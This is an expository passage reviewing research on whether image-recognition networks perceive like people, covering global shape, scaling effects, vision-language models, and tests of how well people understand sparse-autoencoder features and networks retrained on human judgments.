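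The researchers describe this as a trade-off between classification and human-like perception, and attribute the effect of repeated pictures to overfitting. But overfitting does not easily explain why augmentation and regularisation, which counteract it, also lowered the match. A simpler explanation is that a good classifier should represent a clean picture of a dog and a noisy one almost identically. Suppose a network places a noisy copy at a distance of 2.2 from the original and a slightly recoloured copy at 0.5, which matches the order of people's ratings. If further training teaches it to ignore noise, the first distance might shrink to 0.2, reversing the order. The training that helps the network recognise dogs in noise, as people can, also makes it less sensitive to the noise itself.

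People can see that a photograph is noisy and, at the same time, that it shows a dog. The test uses only the transformer's final output, so earlier layers may still contain information about noise. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether larger networks recognise objects by different means from people.

### Global shape

Networks have long done badly on tests of global shape. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which AlexNet and VGG-19 performed poorly on silhouettes, outline figures and pictures of glass figurines. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) rearranged animal silhouettes to disrupt their overall configuration while keeping the local curves the same. This made recognition harder for people but had little effect on the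 networks, which suggests that the networks had not been using the configuration.

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a much larger test in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, in ways that included

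- plain black silhouettes, which keep the outline and remove everything inside it
- patches of texture such as fur, with no outline
- many small copies of an object filling the picture, which keep its inner details but destroy the overall outline.

No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Networks trained on images and text had more human-like accuracy overall than conventional networks, but lost this advantage when the global shape was disrupted or was the only cue left.

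In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name them easily, but most networks labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematodes. These are all ImageNet categories, and a picture full of little crosses does look something like a crossword, so the experiment, like the cue-conflict test, shows only which cue the networks favour when shape and texture conflict. The plain silhouettes are better evidence because they contain no competing texture. But solid black shapes are unlike most training photographs, so some of the networks' difficulty may come from unfamiliarity.

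*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (May 2026) illustrates how large the gap can be. The researchers gave objects the texture of other objects and removed the shading that reveals three-dimensional form, leaving only the outer contour.

| Observer | Shape correctly named | Texture correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 56% |
| Five top-performing networks (average) | 35% | 27% |

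By the usual formula, these networks have a shape bias of 35 / (35 + 27), or 56%. They favour shape, but they name it less than half as often as people do. The tests differed in that people were told which cue to name, while the networks classified the picture. The researchers argue that this difference cannot explain the gap, because people named the shape more often than the networks named either cue.

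More data seems to help networks join separate pieces of an outline, which is one part of perceiving global shape. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested this with objects drawn either as short line segments that follow the contour or as dots, which have no direction. An observer who joins the pieces should do better with the segments. This advantage for segments was larger in networks trained on more data, and those networks were also more accurate and more robust. When the researchers trained networks specifically to join contours, shape bias rose above that of networks trained to favour shape. This second result is stronger evidence because it comes from changing the training rather than comparing existing networks.

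Narrowing the gap takes a great deal of data. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) describe a comparison in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* in which 50 people and 1,038 networks had to recognise objects from 12 everyday categories in highly fragmented pictures. Most of the networks did barely better than guessing, but according to *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, those trained on billions of images began to approach human performance.

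*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) attributes the persistent weakness of CNNs on shape to their design and argues that neither more data nor augmentation will fix it. This claim is too strong for texture preference, since the developmental diet gave a ResNet-50 a human-like shape bias through training alone. It is harder to dismiss for the arrangement of whole objects, where no change in training has yet brought a CNN to the human level. However, all of the many kinds of network in the *iScience* comparison fell behind on silhouettes, so replacing convolution does not appear to solve the problem either.

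Changing the training task may matter more than scale. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested networks that learn from sequences of views of the same scene and information about how the viewer moved. With no training on the test itself, these networks matched the accuracy of 350 people at judging the three-dimensional shape of objects, which Bonnen and colleagues describe as a first. Judging three-dimensional shape is a different task from naming a silhouette, and it is not yet known whether such networks would do better on the outlines in the *iScience* study. Still, the result suggests that some failures on shape come from learning to label single photographs, which larger networks of the usual kind are also trained to do.

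### Vision-language models as observers

Vision-language models learn from pictures and text together. CLIP and SigLIP classify a picture by comparing its representation with those of written labels. Chatbots such as Gemini answer in words, so their results also depend on the question. The hidden-shape test in the developmental diet study showed that a chatbot asked for the best label may name the scene when the researchers wanted the shape.

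Xu and colleagues found that networks like CLIP were the most consistently human-like group in their errors across mild and strong distortions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, came close to AligNet-trained networks on odd-one-out choices without being trained on such choices. Language is one possible reason, but these models were also trained on far more pictures than most of the networks they were compared with, and few comparisons separate the two factors.

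The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that vision-language models that recognised real objects struggled with simpler tasks, such as identifying geometric shapes or telling two overlapping shapes apart. The vision scientist Katherine Storrs compares this to visual form agnosia, a difficulty in perceiving shapes that can follow brain damage. People with that condition usually have trouble recognising objects too, and cases that affect only simple shapes are extremely rare.

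One explanation is that captions usually name objects but seldom describe the length or position of lines. If so, adding precise descriptions of pictures should help more than adding another billion ordinary captions. Chatbots have improved quickly, and models released since that study may already do better on such tasks. A better score would not show that they see the shapes as people do, because a chatbot can reason at length about a picture, while people in these experiments see it for a fraction of a second.

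### Why studies of scale disagree

The studies use different measures of scale, so their results can all be true. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues saw improvement mainly with much larger datasets. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found a decline with more weights and more repetitions of the same pictures. The comparison of 84 networks found a trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with the ClickMe maps, but ImageNet accuracy depends on size, data, design and training method.

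They also compare different things:

| What is compared with people | What happens as networks scale up |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on distorted pictures | Rises, and the best networks match or exceed people on most distortions |
| Which pictures are wrong | Often becomes more similar with more data, but stays below the human ceiling |
| Odd-one-out choices | Improve with richer data and some objectives, but not with size alone |
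| Ratings of image quality | Match declines with size and repeated training |
| Gradient maps | Match declines among the most accurate networks |
| Recognition from silhouettes or broken outlines | More data helps with joining contours, but people remain ahead |

A single change in a network can move two of these measures in opposite directions. Learning to ignore noise raises accuracy on noisy pictures but lowers the match with ratings of image quality. Learning to use the grass around a cow may correct some errors while drawing the gradient map away from the parts that people marked. (The ClickMe decline continued in the 2025 comparison of hundreds of networks, though a gradient map is an imperfect record of what a network relies on.)

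Error consistency could fall as networks improve further, because its maximum possible value drops again once a network is much more accurate than people. Such a decline would reflect the networks' higher accuracy rather than a change in strategy, so comparisons need pictures that people and networks recognize about equally well.

Whether special alignment methods are still worthwhile depends on which of these gaps one wants to close. For similarity, a large image-text network already contains most of what it needs, and in the AligNet study the human data mainly brought out what SigLIP had learned. The gap in global shape remains, since all of the more than 200 networks in the *iScience* study did worse than people on silhouettes. The gains in global shape from contour training and the developmental diet are a reason to change what networks learn from, even for very large models.

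## The six-transformer experiment: whether people understand human-like networks better

Researchers hope that networks that see more like people do will also be easier for people to understand. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026), Colin, Oliver and Serre described this idea as still largely untested.

A network that relies on the same parts of an image as people do may still be hard to understand. Suppose a bird classifier and a birdwatcher both rely on the bird's head. The birdwatcher uses the shape of the beak, while the network uses a mixture of feather texture, contrast with the sky and traces of image compression. Their importance maps would match, but the network's map would not show the birdwatcher that mixture. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that, in tests with real users, such maps were enough to reveal biases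 in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones.

### Testing single units

Researchers often study what a network detects by collecting the images that activate individual units most strongly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how much people learn from such images. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it strongly. The study tested more than 1,900 people on 767 units from nine networks.

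With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger networks nor more training data raised the score. Networks whose decisions on distorted pictures were closer to people's were no easier to understand. Adversarial training helped only when the examples were synthetic images, which a computer makes by following the unit's gradient. This is consistent with adversarially trained networks having more readable gradients. Photographs were still more helpful than synthetic images. The 80% overstates how understandable the networks are, because the two new images came from the extremes of the dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme images for two of the networks, people did much worse.

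*Capability ≠ Interpretability* showed another weakness in this test: people can succeed by elimination. If the weakly activating images show corn and so does one of the two new images, the other new image is probably the answer, whatever the unit responds to. The team repeated the test with the strongly activating images replaced by images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry little information about it. Accuracy should have dropped to chance, 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

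Since elimination helps more with some networks than with others, their raw scores are not comparable. In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Measured from each network's own baseline, the transformer gained about 26 points and the ResNet-50 gained 23, which the team describes as a reversal. But the transformer's lower baseline also left it more room for improvement. As a share of that room, the gains are nearly equal, at 23/40 = 58% for the ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 57% for the transformer. Accounting for the baselines therefore does not show that the transformer is easier to understand.

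### Sparse autoencoders

Another problem with the 2023 test is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A network that has to represent more patterns than it has neurons spreads each pattern over several neurons, so each neuron helps represent several patterns.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate these patterns again. An encoder turns the large network's activations e into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

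z = σ(W₁(e − b) + c), ê = W₂z + b.

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b and c so that the rebuilt activations ê are close to e. In the common TopK version, σ keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each position in z is called a feature and ideally stands for one thing.

Suppose two neurons represent three patterns: fur as (1, 0), wheels as (0, 1) and water as (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron responds to both fur and water, so the images that activate it most strongly are a confusing mixture. If a picture produces the activations (1.4, 1.4), an SAE with one feature for each pattern might score fur at 1.4, wheels at 1.4 and water at 2.0. If it can keep only one feature, it keeps water, because 2.0 × (0.71, 0.71) almost exactly reproduces the original activations. Fur and wheels together would reproduce them equally well but would require two features.

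People find features of this general kind clearer than neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, extracted such features with a related method, non-negative matrix factorisation. They also made it harder to answer by elimination by matching the categories of the weakly and strongly activating images, though they consider this only a partial success. In a ResNet-50, people chose correctly in 85.1% of trials with features and 76.2% with neurons. In VGG16, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%. The ResNet-50 was easier to understand than VGG16 when people saw features, but not when they saw neurons.

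But an SAE's training makes no reference to human concepts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe how a concept such as "striped belly" can split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A general feature can also fail to respond to special cases that have their own features. Larger SAEs can make these problems worse. In tests on pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, features in larger SAEs tended to follow the change less reliably.

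Automatic scores cannot yet replace tests with people. One score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that people agreed with this score in 79.0% of comparisons. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues found that it did not correlate with their own score, which tests whether a language model can predict a feature's activity from a description of the feature. Their score correlated with human performance (0.62), but they measured this on only 14 images.

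### The pointing and describing tasks

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* compared six vision transformers, combining SAE features with two tasks that can't be solved by elimination. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised networks, trained to predict labels. The other four are foundation models about the same size as ViT-B: DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, CLIP, and SigLIP.

The team trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each network's final representations of patches of ImageNet pictures. For each patch, the SAE kept 38 of 7,680 features (38 of 3,840 for ViT-S). The team then used a simple classifier trained on top of each network to select the three features that mattered most to the predicted label of each picture, using the same 559 pictures for every network. This produced between 545 and 1,305 different features per network.

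Participants learned about a feature from nine photographs that activate it strongly, heatmaps of where it responds in each, and a synthetic image. In the pointing task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the describing task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed its quality checks.

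The pointing score, called localizability, depends on a heatmap of the new photograph. If p is the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m is the share below the heatmap's average, the score is

s = 0.5 p / m if p < m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m) / (1 − m) otherwise.

Suppose 70% of a heatmap's pixels are below average heat. A click on a pixel that is hotter than 85% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.75, while a click on one that is hotter than 35% scores 0.25. A pixel of average heat scores 0.5, which the team treats as chance. But someone who clicked at random on this heatmap would average 0.40, and usually less if the heat were more concentrated. The scale therefore scores concentrated features a little too low.

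The describing task has two scores. Plausibility is the similarity, measured with CLIP, between a description and close-ups of the places where the feature responds most strongly. Mismatched descriptions average 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model that compares sentences. Neither score can establish what a feature stands for. CLIP is also one of the six networks being compared, but when the team repeated the scoring with six other image-text models, ViT-B still scored higher than all four foundation models.

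### Supervised networks did better

The table gives the median scores, with localizability as a percentage. The last two columns, from Colin, Oliver and Serre, show how often each network matched people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS and its accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence | Match with THINGS | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
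| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 47.5% | 78.2% |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 50.6% | 78.9% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 41.9% | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 43.3% | 83.9% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 50.7% | 78.2% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 40.8% | 80.0% |

People understood ViT-B's features better than those of any foundation model on all three measures. They felt most confident about DINOv2 but were worst at locating its features. Asking users whether they understand a network is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

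The size of ViT-B's lead depends on the heatmap method. When the team rescored the same clicks with another method, the lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell from second place to fourth. The team reports that the networks' broad order held, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.71, which is not statistically significant for six networks.

The choice of features may also favour the supervised networks. All the features came from ImageNet pictures and mattered for ImageNet labels, and a network trained to predict labels probably has many features for things people can name. The foundation models learned from much broader collections, and their features for other kinds of picture might be easier or harder to understand.

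### What went along with interpretability

The team then looked for properties that the more interpretable networks shared. One was locality, or how concentrated a feature's response is within the image. For a heatmap x with n pixels, they measured it as

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, an even heatmap (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 0 and a fully concentrated one (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1.

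The table shows how strongly several properties correlated with the three measures of interpretability. Coarse and fine similarity mean the same as in the AligNet study.

| Property of the network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality of features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse similarity, THINGS | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse similarity, Levels | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
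| Fine similarity, Levels | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Fine similarity, NIGHTS | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Match with the regions people attend to | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |

Only the correlations in the first two rows are statistically significant. The team concludes that features are easier to understand when they respond to a confined part of the image and when the network groups objects into the same broad categories as people. Alignment with the regions people attend to, which ClickMe maps measure, had no clear relationship with interpretability. If this holds more generally, training a network with the neural harmonizer would not by itself make its features understandable.

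### How much six networks can show

With only six networks, these correlations are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.09 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.84 with THINGS, and −0.76 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.14 with attended regions. Coarse similarity may matter little, and attended regions may matter a lot. The three correlations with ImageNet accuracy are all negative, and a real trade-off between interpretability and capability could easily have produced them. They therefore do not establish the paper's claim that the two are unrelated.

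The paper reports about 33 such correlations. After a strict correction for that many tests, only the one between locality and plausibility would remain significant. The paper also describes its figures as rank correlations, but 0.84 is the Pearson correlation for the scores above. Their rank correlation is 0.77, which would not be significant even without the correction. The weaker result on Levels points the same way as the one on THINGS but doesn't confirm it.

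The result for THINGS looks even more fragile when compared with the AligNet study. In that study, a medium-sized vision transformer trained on ImageNet matched only 35% of the THINGS choices, while ViT-B matched 50.6% in this experiment. The two studies may have used differently trained networks or measured similarity differently, so the difference doesn't mean either figure is wrong. But if ViT-B had scored 35% here, the correlation with localizability would have been about −0.1 instead of 0.84.

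The networks also differ in many ways besides coarse similarity. CLIP matched THINGS as well as ViT-B did, but its localizability was six points lower. DINOv3 matched THINGS only slightly better than DINOv2, yet people located its features much more accurately. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which could explain the second difference.

Locality has the better evidence, but part of its effect may come from how the team explained the features. People saw heatmaps, and a heatmap with one hot spot explains a feature better than one with activity spread across the whole image. Zimmermann and colleagues, whose participants saw no heatmaps, found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how well people understood it. However, they compared individual units, while the newer study compared averages for whole networks. Comparing the roughly 6,000 SAE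 features one by one would be a stronger test.

### Networks retrained on human data and tested with users

Retraining a network on human data gives more direct evidence than comparing existing networks. Liu, Tian and colleagues did this in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023), using a ResNet-18 and two tasks, telling butterflies from moths and detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They showed people a reference picture and asked which of two others looked more like it, collecting 4,000 judgments for the insects and 2,000 for the X-rays. They then trained the network to predict the labels and the similarity judgments together.

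They tested the result by using the network to find examples. For each new picture, it retrieved the most similar training picture from each category. People with no special training then decided which category the new picture belonged to, without seeing the network's own answer. The table shows how often they were right.

| Source of the examples | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
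| Network trained on labels only | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random choice from each category | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Network also trained on human judgments | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The network trained only on labels classified about 97% of pictures correctly in both tasks, yet on the insects its examples were worse than random ones. So a very accurate network can still measure similarity in a way that misleads people. The content of the human judgments probably mattered, too. Liu and colleagues tested this with artificial insects and a simulated user. When they replaced the similarity judgments with ones derived from the labels alone, the user's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 72.3%. They did not repeat this control with people.

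These benefits are large, but they measure how well people do the task rather than how well they understand the network. Participants used the network to find similar pictures and could do well without knowing anything about its decisions. In another condition, people saw the closest example from the category the network predicted and the least similar example from the other category. With the retrained network, this raised accuracy to 97.8% on the insects and 90.0% on the X-rays. Liu and colleagues warn that such examples push people towards the network's answer, which could lead them to rely on the network too much.

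*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) found that detectors trained with human guidance also helped non-experts spot fake faces, the original task for CYBORG, more than ordinary detectors did. People did better when they saw the detector's decision than when they saw its saliency map. This suggests that the benefit came at least partly from better advice, since a map should help more than a decision alone if users need to follow the detector's reasoning.

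No one appears to have published an experiment that retrained a network on human data and then measured whether people could predict or understand it better than a suitable control.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could start by comparing how well people understand three versions of the same transformer: the original, one trained on AligNet, and one trained on UnaligNet, the control without human judgments. If people understood the AligNet version better than the UnaligNet one, the human judgments would be the likely cause. A similar test of the harmonizer would need the control with mismatched maps described earlier.

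The pointing and describing tasks could measure how well people understand each version's features. The researchers would need to train several SAEs per network, because an SAE's features depend on its random starting point. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, only about half of the features of CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match in a second SAE. The researchers should also measure how local each version's features are, to see whether human judgments make features clearer by making them more local or in some other way.

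People can understand a network's features without understanding its decisions, so the experiment should also ask them to predict what label the network will give to new pictures. Many of these should be pictures that the network gets wrong. When the network is right, people can predict its answer by naming the object themselves, so a more accurate network would seem easier to understand even if they had learned nothing about how it works.
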